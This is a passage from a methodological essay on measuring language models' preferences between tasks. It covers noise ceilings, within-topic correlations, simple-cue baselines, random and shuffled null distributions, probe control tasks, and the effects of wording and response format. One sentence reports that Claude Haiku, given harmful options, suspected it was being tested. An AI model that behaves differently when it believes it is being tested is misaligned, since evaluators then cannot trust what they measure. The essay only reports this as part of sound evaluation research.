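In this example, reaching the noise ceiling doesn't rule out a simple cue either. A rule that predicts +2 for every harmless task and −2 for every harmful one correlates with a single run at √0.8 = 0.89, which is exactly the ceiling. The rule would also get about 75% of pairs right, because it is almost always right about the half of pairs that contain one task from each group and can only guess on the other half.

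The mix of tasks changes the correlation between runs even if the model stays the same. If a quarter of the tasks are harmful, the variance between groups falls to 0.25 × 0.75 × 4² = 3 and the correlation falls to 0.75. If a tenth are harmful, the correlation is 0.59.

Real models probably have some preferences within each group. Suppose the true scores now also vary within the groups, with a variance of 1. The total variance in a run is then 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

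| Rule | Correlation with one run, all tasks | Correlation within each group |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts only the group average | 0.82 | 0 |
| Predicts every true score | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Getting the order within the groups completely right adds only 0.09 to the overall correlation. A rule that captured half of that order would add even less, which would be hard to notice.

Gilg and colleagues used a more varied pool of tasks, but about a quarter of the tasks they fitted came from BailBench and STRESS-TEST, and the earlier report found that Gemma strongly avoids harmful requests. Some of the 0.867 correlation must come from this avoidance. Harm is unlikely to explain all of it, because dropping BailBench barely changed the probe's direction (similarity 0.959), whereas dropping Alpaca's ordinary instructions changed it far more. This evidence is indirect, since harmful requests from other sources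 stayed in the fit. A correlation among the harmless test tasks alone would better show how much harm contributes.

### Correlations within kinds of task

The two-group example shows why researchers must report the within-kind correlations recommended earlier. They can calculate a correlation within each topic and average the results, or they can subtract each topic's average from both the predicted and measured scores and then correlate what remains across all topics. Neither method gives credit for predicting that mathematics ranks above harmful requests.

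Within-topic correlations will be lower than the overall one, partly because noise matters more when the true scores are close together. With runs correlating at 0.94, noise makes up 6% of the variance across the whole pool. Suppose the variance of scores within one topic is a quarter of the pool's, while the noise stays the same. Noise then makes up 6/25, or 24%, of the topic's variance, so the topic's reliability is 0.76 and its ceiling is 0.87 rather than 0.97. Each topic therefore needs its own ceiling, based on the correlation between two runs within that topic.

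Noise can also differ between topics. In the GPT-OSS-120B experiment, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* found that the probe did poorly on topics related to safety. The model had refused about 35% of harmful requests, 34% of security and legal tasks, and 26% of attempts to manipulate it. The probe did better on these topics when they were left out of the fit than when they were included, the opposite of the usual pattern. The author's explanation is that refusals made the scores erratic, so including those topics added noise to the fit. If that is right, the low correlations reflect how the study handled refusals more than whether the model's ranking extends to such tasks.

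Correlations within a topic are imprecise when the topic has few tasks. If 1,000 test tasks are split evenly between 14 topics, each topic has about 71. A correlation of 0.5 from 71 tasks has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.30 to 0.66, which is too wide to compare topics. The average correlation over all 14 topics is much more precise. A researcher who cares about a particular topic, such as medical advice, should include several hundred unseen tasks on it.

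### Baselines for simple cues

Within-topic correlations control only for cues that separate topics. A cue such as length could still order the tasks within each topic. The researcher should test each simple cue directly by fitting a rule that uses only that cue on the same tasks and scoring it on the same unseen tasks.

| Baseline | Prediction for an unseen task | What it means if the baseline matches the main rule |
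|---|---|---|
| Topic mean | The average score of fitted tasks on its topic | The main rule may only separate topics |
| Harmfulness | A score based on a rating of how harmful the request is | The ranking may be little more than avoidance of harm |
| Length | A score based on the number of words | The model may favour long or short requests whatever they ask |
| Another model's ranking | The score that the other model's choices give the same task | The main rule may capture only what the models have in common |

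A topic mean gives no prediction for tasks from a left-out topic. The effect of length may have to be modelled with a curve instead of a straight line, because a model could favour medium-length requests over very short and very long ones.

Gilg and colleagues give no results for these four baselines. The comparison with the stronger text encoder partly makes up for this, because the probe outperforms the encoder, whose output likely reflects topic and harmfulness. But that comparison can't show how close a harmfulness rating alone would come to the probe's 0.867.

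The main rule may beat a baseline and still owe most of its success to the same cue. A partial correlation estimates what remains after accounting for the cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule's predictions correlate with measured scores at 0.85, harmfulness ratings correlate with measured scores at 0.75 in absolute terms, and the predictions correlate with the ratings at 0.80. The partial correlation is

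(0.85 − 0.75 × 0.80) / √((1 − 0.75²) × (1 − 0.80²)) = 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.63

The rule therefore predicts a good deal that harmfulness doesn't. If the rule's correlation with the measured scores had been 0.60 instead of 0.85, the numerator would have been zero. The same calculation works for several cues at once if the researcher first combines them into a single prediction.

Another model's ranking is the most demanding of these baselines, because it covers cues that nobody thought to list. For example, if two models both rank requests with garbled formatting low, each model's ranking will help predict the other's. Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of about 0.79 between different models' category orders, which suggests that this baseline would often do well. If it predicted as well as the main rule, claim 4 could still be true, because the ranking would still extend to unseen tasks,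 but we would learn little from it about what distinguishes this model from others.

The commenter who criticised the small encoder also proposed a version that uses activations. A researcher would fit one probe to predict model A's scores from A's own activations, and another to predict the same scores from model B's activations. If A's activations predict better, they may contain information about A's preferences that B's activations lack, or they may just represent the text better. To distinguish these explanations, the commenter wanted the test repeated on B's scores. A's activations would predict those better too if they only represented text better, but B's should do better if each model's activations carry its own preferences.

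*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a plan to try this, but warns that models have similar preferences, which makes the results hard to interpret. Gilg and colleagues don't report such a test, although they have probes for two models and took all their tasks from the same five datasets. One way around the similarity is to look mainly at unseen tasks that the two models rank very differently. The researcher should pick those tasks using one run and score the predictions on another, because the largest disagreements in any single run will include many where one model's score is badly wrong.

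## What random choices would score, and negative controls

Comparing a prediction rule with simpler rules shows which cues it could be using, but the researcher also needs to know what the test would score if the model had no ranking. When choices are made by coin flip, about half of pairwise predictions are right and the correlation between two runs is near 0, but a standard measure of consistency averages 0.5 with five tasks. Each statistic therefore needs its own null distribution, the spread of scores it gives when there is no real pattern.

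### How well unrelated rankings agree

If two rankings of n tasks have nothing to do with each other, their Spearman correlation is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of

1 / √(n − 1)

The correlation between two unrelated rankings averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.30 for 12 tasks and 0.03 for 1,000. With 12 tasks, unrelated rankings correlate at 0.5 or more about one time in twenty. With 1,000 tasks, a correlation of 0.1 is three standard deviations above 0, so chance would rarely produce it, but a ranking that repeats this weakly would still be useless for predicting choices.

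The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 1,000 tasks come from 50 templates, and a task's template largely determines its place in both rankings, the standard deviation is closer to 1/√49, or 0.14.

Rankings of kinds of task have wide null distributions because there are so few kinds. The two invented orders of five kinds in the first section had a tau of 0.8. Of the 120 possible orders of five kinds, one matches a given order exactly and four differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, so a tau of 0.8 or more arises by chance 4.2% of the time. A researcher who tests 20 models this way should expect about one to reach 0.8 even if none has a stable order. With ten kinds, the number that Wang and colleagues used, the chance falls to about 1 in 5,600. Adding tasks to each kind makes the order steadier but doesn't change these odds.

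### Cycles among random choices

A triad is a set of three tasks, which makes three pairs. Each pair can go either way, so there are eight possible patterns, two of which are cycles. Random choices therefore produce a cycle in a quarter of triads, compared with under 1% for the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested.

The cycle rate also depends on how many answers the researcher collects per pair. Suppose a model has a real ranking but picks the higher-ranked task with probability p in every pair. With one answer per pair, a fraction p(1 − p) of triads will be cycles. The rate is 9% when p is 90%, but 21% when p is 70%, which is hard to tell from the 25% that coin flips give. Taking the majority of 20 answers per pair, and flipping a coin for ties, cuts the 21% to about 3%. For a model that chooses at random, the rate stays at 25% however many answers the researcher collects.

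Position bias also raises the cycle rate, because the winner then depends on the random order of the options. On the Quora questions, Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. The correlation was −0.60 without the models that had strong position bias. On a set of occupational tasks, the 13 models without strong position bias showed no clear trend.

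The statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith turned the number of cyclic triads, d, into a coefficient of consistence that runs from 0 to 1. For an odd number of tasks it is

ζ = 1 − 24d / (n³ − n)

For an even number, n³ − 4n replaces n³ − n. The coefficient is 0 when there are as many cycles as the number of tasks allows. The researcher doesn't have to search for the cycles, because each task's number of wins, w, is enough:

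d = n(n − 1)(2n − 1) / 12 − ½ Σ w²

Suppose five tasks win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons (invented numbers). Then the number of cycles, d, is 15 − 13 = 2. The maximum is 5, so ζ is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Random choices would score at least this high 47% of the time, because 480 of the 1,024 possible sets of results for the ten pairs contain two cycles or fewer. They would get a perfect score of 1 in 12% of cases.

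When choices are coin flips and n is odd, the coefficient averages 3 / (n + 1), so it falls from 0.5 with five tasks to 0.03 with 101. Its spread also shrinks as tasks are added. With twenty tasks, coin flips make about 285 of the 1,140 triads cyclic, give or take 15. The coefficient is therefore nearly useless for detecting non-random choices among a handful of tasks, but very sensitive with a few dozen.

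### Three ways to build a random baseline

Most other scores have no ready formula for the null distribution, so the researcher has to simulate it. The simulation can randomise the ranking, the answers or the link between tasks and scores.

| Baseline | What stays intact | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random rankings: a simulated model chooses without error by an arbitrary order | The tasks, the pairs and perfect consistency | Whether an arbitrary ranking would show the same pattern, such as long tasks winning |
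| Random choices: a coin flip replaces every answer | The number of answers and the methods of sampling and fitting | Whether the procedure creates a ranking from nothing |
| Shuffled tasks: the real scores go to the wrong tasks | The scores, their noise and any cycles behind them | Whether a rule has found a link between a task and its score |

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, used random rankings to study choices between numbers, names and invented cities. For each set, they generated 25,000 random orders, used each order to decide the same comparisons, and recorded how often items with a given feature won. These win rates can be far from 50%. In one random order that they print, palindromic numbers such as 626 won only 32% of their comparisons with other numbers. Few pairs contained exactly one palindrome,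 so the win rate could vary widely by chance.

Random choices have to go through the whole procedure. If the sampling method picks later pairs based on earlier results, the researcher must let it pick new pairs for the random choices, because the pairs it picked for the real model reflect the real ranking. Simulating a more complex chooser is also useful, such as one that answers A 80% of the time and refuses most harmful tasks but otherwise has no preferences. Any ranking this chooser produces comes from its position bias and its refusals.

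Shuffled tasks are the right baseline for a rule that predicts unseen tasks. The first section described a single shuffle of this kind. Repeating it many times, and choosing α afresh each time, gives a null distribution for the rule's correlation with the real scores of the unseen tasks. After N shuffles, of which k do at least as well as the real rule, the p-value is

(k + 1) / (N + 1)

If none of 200 shuffles matches the real rule, p is 1/201, or 0.005.

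A rule that only recognises harmful requests will easily pass this test. Shuffling scores only within each kind of task is stricter. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this kind of control for probes that predict from a model's internal states whether it will succeed on a question. Success rates differ by position, so a probe could do well by inferring which position a state came from. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which left each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes at the main layers did better than their shuffled versions.

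Shuffling within each kind of task preserves that kind's average score. In the last invented example of harmless and harmful tasks, a rule that predicted only the group average had a correlation of 0.82 with a run, and one that predicted every true score reached 0.91. Shuffling within the groups would give a null distribution centred near 0.82, so only the 0.09 above that would count as evidence that the rule can order tasks of the same kind. Tasks from one template should move together in any shuffle, or the null distribution will be too narrow.

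### Why the null score is often not 50%

A rule can predict choices well without using any information about the unseen task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher compares each unseen task with ten reference tasks. Whatever the unseen task is, the model chooses five of the reference tasks 80% of the time and rejects the other five 80% of the time. A rule that uses only the reference task then predicts 80% of choices correctly. Shuffling the unseen tasks doesn't affect this rule, so the null score is also 80%.

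In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) predicted models' choices between statements of graded intensity and 30 fixed comparison statements. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly picked trial in which the model chose the graded statement gets a higher prediction than one in which it didn't. The real grades gave an AUC of 91.8%. A rule with no information would score 50%, but shuffling the grades 200 times gave a null score of 66.4%. The null was higher because the formula kept a separate term for each comparison statement, and models choose some of those statements less often than others. The grades therefore account for 25.4 points, rather than the 41.8 that a comparison with 50% would suggest.

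The null score also depends on the number of possible answers. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels scored 50% on a parity problem, which has two possible answers, but about 18% on a problem about rearranging three objects, which has six possible answers.

Random choices also score better when the ordering is fitted to them afterwards. Blumer and colleagues measured inconsistency as the share of choices that conflict with the best-fitting ordering. With three tasks, coin flips fit some ordering perfectly three quarters of the time. Otherwise they form a cycle, and one of the three choices conflicts with the best ordering. The average conflict rate is therefore 1/12, or about 8%. This average rises towards 50% as the number of tasks grows, so a conflict rate of 8% would be far better than chance with 200 tasks but no better than chance with three.

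### The economists' benchmark

Economists ran into this problem decades ago, when they tested whether shoppers' purchases could come from a stable ranking of goods. The test looks for contradictions, such as a shopper who buys basket X when basket Y is affordable and later buys Y when X is cheaper. If one budget contains everything the other does, purchases can't contradict each other in this way, so every shopper passes.

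In *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, Bronars (1987) proposed comparing real shoppers with simulated ones who divide their whole budget at random. The test's power is the share of random shoppers who fail. If only a tenth of them fail, a pass is very weak evidence that a real shopper has consistent preferences.

*Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) makes random behaviour the null hypothesis. It uses a permutation test and counts a shopper as approximately rational only if their purchases are too orderly to be explained by random behaviour. The older approach counted a shopper as rational unless their purchases contained a contradiction.

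PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, a documentation page for a software library, describes a test in which GPT-4o-mini chose among five actions, such as ways to route a support ticket. For each case, the model chose from each of the ten possible pairs and from five sets of three. At temperature 0, between 74% and 92% of configurations were free of contradictions, depending on the scenario. The page gives no figure for random choices, but they would pass about 0.05% of the time, because only 120 of the 2¹⁰ × 3⁵ = 248,832 possible patterns of choice match a ranking.

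If the same study had used three actions and three pairs, random choices would have passed in six of eight cases (75%), so a pass rate of 74% would not have been evidence of a ranking.

Random choice is a weak baseline, and economists have criticised it as too naive. A model that always took the first action in a fixed list would pass PrefGraph's test every time. Researchers can add tougher baselines, such as a simulated chooser that picks the longer task 80% of the time, and report how often each one passes.

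### Control tasks for probes

A flexible probe can memorise meaningless scores. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags.

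| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones. The two probes do equally well on real tags, but the more flexible one does almost as well on random tags, so its success on real tags is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

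The probes could predict random tags in new sentences because most of the words had already appeared in training. But if every task gets its own random score, nothing in the fit can help predict the score of an unseen task, so a rule that succeeds anyway must be benefiting from leakage.

A more demanding control gives each topic a random score shared by all its tasks. A probe that can distinguish topics will then do well on unseen tasks from familiar topics, but should fail on topics left out of the fit. Gilg and colleagues' probe for Gemma lost little accuracy on left-out topics, so memorised topic scores can't be the main reason for its success.

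*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this method because the random tags make an unnatural problem. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn the control. When the study replaced the trained language model with a random one, accuracy on the random tags fell substantially, so it also depends on the model's internal states. For a task ranking, poor predictions of random topic scores could mean that the activations represent topics poorly, rather than that the probe cannot memorise the scores.

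### The same task under two labels

The researcher has to query the model itself to learn how it behaves when it has no reason to prefer one task over another, because simulations and shuffles can't show this. The queries have to use the same prompt and settings as in the main study.

The easiest control is to offer the same task as both options, for example the diabetes meal plan as A and again as B. A model without position or label bias will pick each half the time. If it picks A 80% of the time, the position term in the Bradley-Terry model is about ln 4 = 1.39 for this pair, and a preference between tasks can't have affected the estimate. If a study labels the options with random identifiers, as Chawla and colleagues did, the control can also show whether some identifiers are picked more often than others.

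A bias between identical options doesn't invalidate a counterbalanced ranking, but averaging will make preferences look weaker than they are. An even split doesn't exclude bias in ordinary pairs. The model may respond to identical options as a trick question, or its bias may appear only when two different tasks are nearly tied.

The researcher can estimate measurement error from the exact duplicates added to the pool at the start. Half the average squared difference between the two copies' scores estimates the error variance of a single score. If 40 duplicated tasks gave an average squared difference of 0.22 (an invented figure), the error variance would be 0.11 and the standard error 0.33, which matches the earlier formula's result for 36 comparisons per task. A much larger standard error would mean that something besides sampling affects the scores, perhaps the particular opponents each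 copy was compared with.

The same figure gives an estimate of reliability. If the variance of all measured scores is 1.2, reliability is about 1 − 0.11/1.2 = 0.91. Comparing duplicates can't detect a bias that affects both copies equally, such as a preference for long descriptions.

### Codes in place of tasks

Another control replaces each task with a meaningless code, such as "Task VK-38", and asks the usual question. The researcher can draw new codes for every comparison or keep each task's code fixed, and the two versions detect different faults.

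If each run uses new codes, no row in the researcher's spreadsheet keeps the same content between runs, so the rankings of rows from two runs should be unrelated. If they correlate at several times 1/√(n − 1), the procedure is producing the order. A likely cause is position bias combined with a fixed option order.

If the codes are fixed, a repeatable ranking may reflect the model's bias towards certain letters or numbers. In that case the codes aren't neutral, and any labels attached to real tasks also need to vary at random. A model with no such bias would give unrelated rankings with fixed codes too.

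Neither version can rule out a cue in the task descriptions, because the codes have replaced the descriptions. A model may also refuse to choose between tasks it knows nothing about, and if it refuses often, there would be too few answers for the control to be useful.

### A neutral question about other items

A rule fitted to task choices may have captured which text the model tends to pick regardless of the question. To test this, the researcher can show the model two statements, such as two facts about copper, and ask it only to select one.

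A stable model may well select consistently between factual statements, perhaps favouring the better-known fact, so consistency doesn't count as a failure. The control tests whether the frozen rule for tasks also predicts these selections. If the rule comes as close to the noise ceiling for statements as it does for unseen tasks, it probably reflects a general tendency to select certain text, and the researcher shouldn't describe it as a rule about what the model would rather do.

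If the rule fitted to tasks predicts choices between statements poorly, the result is harder to interpret, because statements differ in form from requests and the rule may fail only because the input is unfamiliar. Fitting a second rule to the statements and applying it to the tasks helps. If each rule predicts choices well for new items of the kind it was fitted to and badly for the other kind, the two kinds of choice probably depend on different features. That still wouldn't show that the features behind task choices amount to wanting to do the tasks.

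### When meaningless items have a stable ranking too

Models have repeatable leanings even where nothing seems to be at stake. When Blumer and colleagues asked five models to choose between numbers below 1,000, each model favoured the higher number in 70% to 79% of pairs. The models also favoured first names that were common among babies born in 2020. One model, choosing between cities it had invented, preferred those named after mythology to those named after medieval trades under nearly every wording of the question.

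These choices are fairly consistent. In an older set of comparisons that covered every pair, the majority choice across 50 wordings conflicted with the best single ordering in 7% of cases for names, 9% for cities and 17% for numbers. Each wording alone also gave more consistent choices than random guessing.

Blumer and colleagues also constructed pairs to isolate one feature at a time. A formula fitted to the original choices predicted win rates in these pairs with a correlation of 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names. A rule that predicts choices between meaningless items can therefore pass something close to the test for claim 4.

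The results for numbers undermine the argument that choices this consistent must reflect something the model cares about. When the model was asked which number it would put first, one of the most consistent wordings, only 0.2% of its choices conflicted with the best ordering, presumably because it took the question as a request for numerical order rather than a preference. When it was asked which number it personally fancied, a third of its choices conflicted. These results don't show that task rankings are equally empty, since a person can have a favourite number and still much prefer gardening to filing.

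*Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026), a preprint by a single researcher, shows that models can respond consistently to a task without doing what it requires. Seven models had to hint at a hidden pair of objects by choosing one option from a fixed menu, in a game simple enough that the quality of each hint could be calculated. The choices depended reliably on the pair in all 21 combinations of model and scoring rule (there were three rules). But in eight combinations the choices were no different from random ones on the scale used to compare the models' strategies, and in five the hints described the pair worse than random hints would.

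Huynh could calculate the right reference point, but nobody can do that for a model's preferences between tasks. A researcher can still measure whether an arbitrary leaning is strong enough to explain those preferences. Suppose a model favours 812 over 14 when it chooses between bare numbers, and favours writing metaphors over sorting words. The researcher labels the metaphor task 812 and the sorting task 14, counterbalances the order of the tasks, and repeats the test with the labels swapped. If metaphors win 88% of the time with the favoured number and 80% without it (invented figures), the log odds are 1.99 and 1.39. Half their sum, 1.69, is the preference between the tasks, and half their difference, 0.30, is the effect of the numbers. A leaning of that size could reorder nearly tied tasks but couldn't explain why metaphors win. If sorting won whenever it was labelled 812, the model's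 preference between the two tasks would be weaker than its leaning between the two numbers.

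## Varying the wording, response format and persona

Before testing changes to a prompt, a researcher has to decide which ones ought to affect the ranking. Labelling a task 812 instead of 14 shouldn't make a model more willing to do it, so if the label reorders the ranking, something is wrong with the measurement. Telling the model that it hates mathematics should make it less willing to solve a maths problem, so something is also wrong if the ranking stays the same.

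### Which changes ought to matter

A change to the question is cosmetic if someone with settled preferences would have no reason to answer differently. Using synonyms, changing labels and requesting the answer in JSON, a structured text format that software can read, are all cosmetic by that standard. Changing the persona is not, because a different character is then answering. Some changes are hard to classify.

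| Change | Example | What should happen to the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | "Which would you rather do?" becomes "Which would you prefer to work on?" | It stays the same |
| Labels | A and B become 1 and 2 | It stays the same |
| Response format | A sentence becomes a JSON field | It stays the same |
| Neutral option | The model may answer "no preference" | Close pairs become ties, but clear preferences remain |
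| Reasoning | The model thinks before it answers | Unclear |
| Surrounding job | The model chooses while writing a news article | Unclear |
| Instruction about a topic | "You hate cheese" | Tasks about cheese fall and the others keep their order |
| Persona | "You are a mathematician to your core" | Anything may move |

Changes to the option order, the program used to reach the model and the language of the prompt are also meant to be cosmetic. The section on position covers them.

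Telling the model to hate cheese tests whether its ranking is sensitive to what a task involves. If a recipe for cheese soufflé keeps its place after that instruction, the model may be choosing by length or some other unrelated cue. Gilg and colleagues gave both of their models instructions of this kind. For tasks on the named subject, the change in the probe's score correlated with the change in the model's choices at about 0.95.

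### Rewording compared with repetition

A study of wording needs a control in which the wording stays the same, because models sometimes change their answers even when the prompt is identical. Gan, Dong and Li (2026) included one in *BiAxisBias*. They asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, using five questions with the same meaning. The models changed their answer at least once for 17.1% of model-stereotype pairs.

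That figure overstates the effect of wording, because five answers have more chances to differ than two or three. On a subset of 40 statements per model, Gan and colleagues compared three wordings with three identical calls. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and in 6.3% with identical prompts, even at temperature 0, so rewording added about four percentage points.

Larger changes to the question had larger effects. When Gan and colleagues turned the same stereotypes into four kinds of test, such as agreeing with a statement or choosing between two sentences, nine of the 28 pairs of models swapped places in the ranking from most to least biased. The study ranked models rather than tasks, but its results suggest that five synonymous wordings of one question are a weak test of whether a result depends on format.

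### Twelve tasks in two response formats

One small study varied the response format for a task ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose between 12 tasks, but not do them, in response to five question templates. Ten of the tasks were Claude Opus 4's five favourites and five least favourites, as listed in Anthropic's report on that model. The favourites included designing a deep-sea creature and explaining how to build a cheap water filter. The least favourite tasks were seriously harmful, such as creating a lethal virus or sabotaging nuclear power plants. The remaining two tasks were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like".

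In one format, the model answered in free text of up to 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), and a second model, GPT-4.1 nano, judged which task the first had chosen. In the other format, structured output forced the model to name one of the two tasks. The researcher fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each set of answers and set the rating of "Do nothing" to zero.

Every task's rating had the same sign for both models and in both formats, so the same tasks were always rated better than doing nothing. The sizes of the ratings often differed. For some tasks, the confidence intervals from the two formats didn't overlap, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the difference between formats.

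Refusals explain part of it. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked, which left little data about the order of those tasks and made their intervals much wider. Structured output didn't allow refusals, so it gave more information about the bottom of the ranking, but the forced answers may not reflect any preference. Free text also showed that Haiku sometimes suspected a test, which a JSON field would have hidden. When given Holocaust denial and a plan to indoctrinate students, it called the requests a test of whether it would cooperate.

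The researcher tentatively attributes the other differences to free text giving the model more room to reason. The design can't confirm this, because the two formats also differ in the use of JSON and the freedom to refuse. Two more conditions would help separate these effects. One would use JSON with a field for reasoning and a "neither" option, and the other free text with an instruction to name a task and nothing else.

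Score differences also look unstable across formats when the tasks are extreme. If a model chooses the water filter over the virus 98% of the time in one format and 99.5% in the other (invented figures), the Bradley-Terry differences are ln 49 = 3.9 and ln 199 = 5.3. The difference grows by more than a third, although the model's behaviour hardly changes.

The study also asked the models to choose between sequences of two tasks, using structured output only. If ratings add up, a task rated +2 followed by one rated −1 should have a combined rating of +1. The sums correlated with the measured ratings of the sequences, but far from perfectly. For GPT-5 mini, a straight line through the results predicted ratings that were too low for sequences of its lowest-rated tasks and too high for sequences it rated closer to neutral. This may be because one harmful task is enough to make an option unacceptable,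 so a second lowers the rating only a little more. Haiku rated many single tasks above doing nothing but rated sequences of those tasks below it, perhaps because two tasks are more work than one.

The experiment resembles an easy test of claim 4, that a rule fitted on some tasks can place others. Adding up ratings is a simple rule for options that have no score yet, but the options here are sequences made up entirely of tasks that already have scores.

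Twelve extreme tasks can show very little about rank order. If two rankings both put the five favourites first, the two neutral options next and the harmful tasks last, but the order within each group is random, Spearman's rho between them would still average 0.86. Even if one ranking reversed the other's order within every group, rho would be 0.71. A researcher could therefore get a high correlation between formats from these tasks without learning whether either model ranks the deep-sea creature above the water filter in both. The agreement on signs is good evidence that both models avoid serious harm in either format, but almost no evidence of how they rank ordinary requests.

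### Ratings, choices and free answers

Two larger studies compare ways of asking in more detail, though both measure values rather than task rankings. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions. The study reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the full text of the answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between people's answers in different countries.

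They then asked the models to judge job applications. GPT-4o had rewritten 600 cover letters in pairs that differed in cultural tone, for example individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. Khan and colleagues changed the method of judging in four ways:

| Change | Largest effect on any dimension | Dimensions with a significant effect, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each alone | 0.168 | 3 |
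| Asking for reasons or only a rating | 0.770 | 3 |
| A scale of four, five or six points | 0.088 | 5 |
| Judging as a hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.367 | 3 |

The first two effects are differences between two averages, and the last two measure the spread of three averages, so each effect can be compared only with the other in its pair. Asking for reasons had a larger effect than switching between comparisons and ratings, and the role had a larger effect than the length of the scale.

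Khan and colleagues assume that none of the four changes should alter a preference, which is doubtful for the role. Their hiring manager works for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", while the career coach and the applicant get no such description. Changing the role had its largest effect on the choice between long-term and short-term orientation, which a reference to progress could reasonably influence. A test of role alone would have kept the organisation the same for all three.

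The study also tested whether a few cultural dimensions could predict the rest. Groupings of countries based on one or two dimensions matched those based on all six only slightly better than chance. The same was true of survey data from people, so this failure to extrapolate isn't unique to language models. It still shows that consistent answers to one set of questions are poor evidence about answers to another set.

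*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 configurations (a configuration is a model with fixed settings) on the same 5,144 situations in three response formats. The model rated each possible response separately, chose between pairs of responses shown in both orders, and wrote its own answer. In one example, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice. When it had to choose between responses, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. The answer it wrote itself was about legal options, safety and regaining control.

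Only 17 of the 35 configurations gave enough usable answers to compare ratings with choices. The median configuration chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half right. All 17 did better than chance in each of the four sets of situations, but only ten met every criterion that Chetvergov and colleagues set in advance. The other seven are weak evidence against consistency, since they also did better than chance.

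The agreement was lower when free answers were involved. Chetvergov and colleagues used scoring models to turn each configuration's responses into a ranking of ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. The median rank correlations were:

- 0.73 between ratings and choices
- 0.50 between choices and free answers
- 0.43 between ratings and free answers

Correlations between unrelated rankings of ten values have a standard deviation of 0.33, so a correlation of 0.43 from a single configuration would be weak evidence. A median of 0.43 across 17 configurations is stronger evidence, but the same scorer labelled all the texts, and its biases could shift all the correlations in the same direction. The main scorer also found no value in almost half of the free answers, so the lower correlations may reflect poor scoring of free text as well as real differences in what the models expressed.

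Task rankings avoid some of this problem, because a judge can usually tell which of two tasks a model has started, while it is much harder to tell from an essay whether the model favours security or benevolence. STONIC's drop from ratings to free answers is still a good reason to include at least one format in which the model works on a task instead of naming it.

### Reasoning, neutral options and the surrounding job

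Turning reasoning on could make a ranking more accurate. A model that has to answer immediately may respond to a superficial cue, such as the first few words of a task, and a few sentences of reasoning may let it consider the rest. But reasoning could also create a preference. A model that starts by listing the benefits of each task may choose the more useful one when it would otherwise have chosen the more interesting one.

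The cover-letter experiment can't show which of these happens, because its prompt asked for reasons before the rating but its answer template put the rating first. If the models followed the template, they wrote their reasons after the rating, and the large effect came from the request to explain.

A researcher can correct for noise when measuring how much reasoning changes the task order. Suppose the ranking without reasoning has a reliability of 0.80, the ranking with reasoning has a reliability of 0.90, and the two correlate at 0.70 (invented figures). Noise alone would limit the correlation to √(0.80 × 0.90) = 0.85, so the estimated correlation between the noise-free rankings is 0.70 / 0.85 = 0.82. The two modes agree on most of the order. The researcher should report both rankings separately, since nothing in the data shows that one is the model's real ranking.

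Adding a neutral option can also change a model's apparent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries above lives in others when it had to choose. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 11 countries and a five-point scale whose midpoint was "No preference". GPT-4o picked the midpoint for every pair, but the inequality returned on a four-point scale without a midpoint. Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent values are largely a product of how the question is asked.

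That conclusion is reasonable if "valuing" lives unequally means the model would defend or act on the difference when it had an alternative. But the forced choices may reflect a real leaning. GPT-4o has probably learned that treating lives as equal is the acceptable answer, and the midpoint lets it give that answer every time. The leaning could reappear in a deployment that forced it to choose. A model may use the midpoint less for ordinary tasks, where no principle requires indifference. A researcher can offer "no preference" in one format and check whether the remaining choices follow the same order as the forced ones.

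The job a model is doing when it makes a choice is perhaps the hardest variation to classify. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and with no job. In its test with countries, Llama-3.3-70B's choices differed significantly between jobs in 37% of comparisons, between paraphrases in 10%, and between temperatures in 5%. The temperature figure is no higher than chance would produce at the 5% significance threshold.

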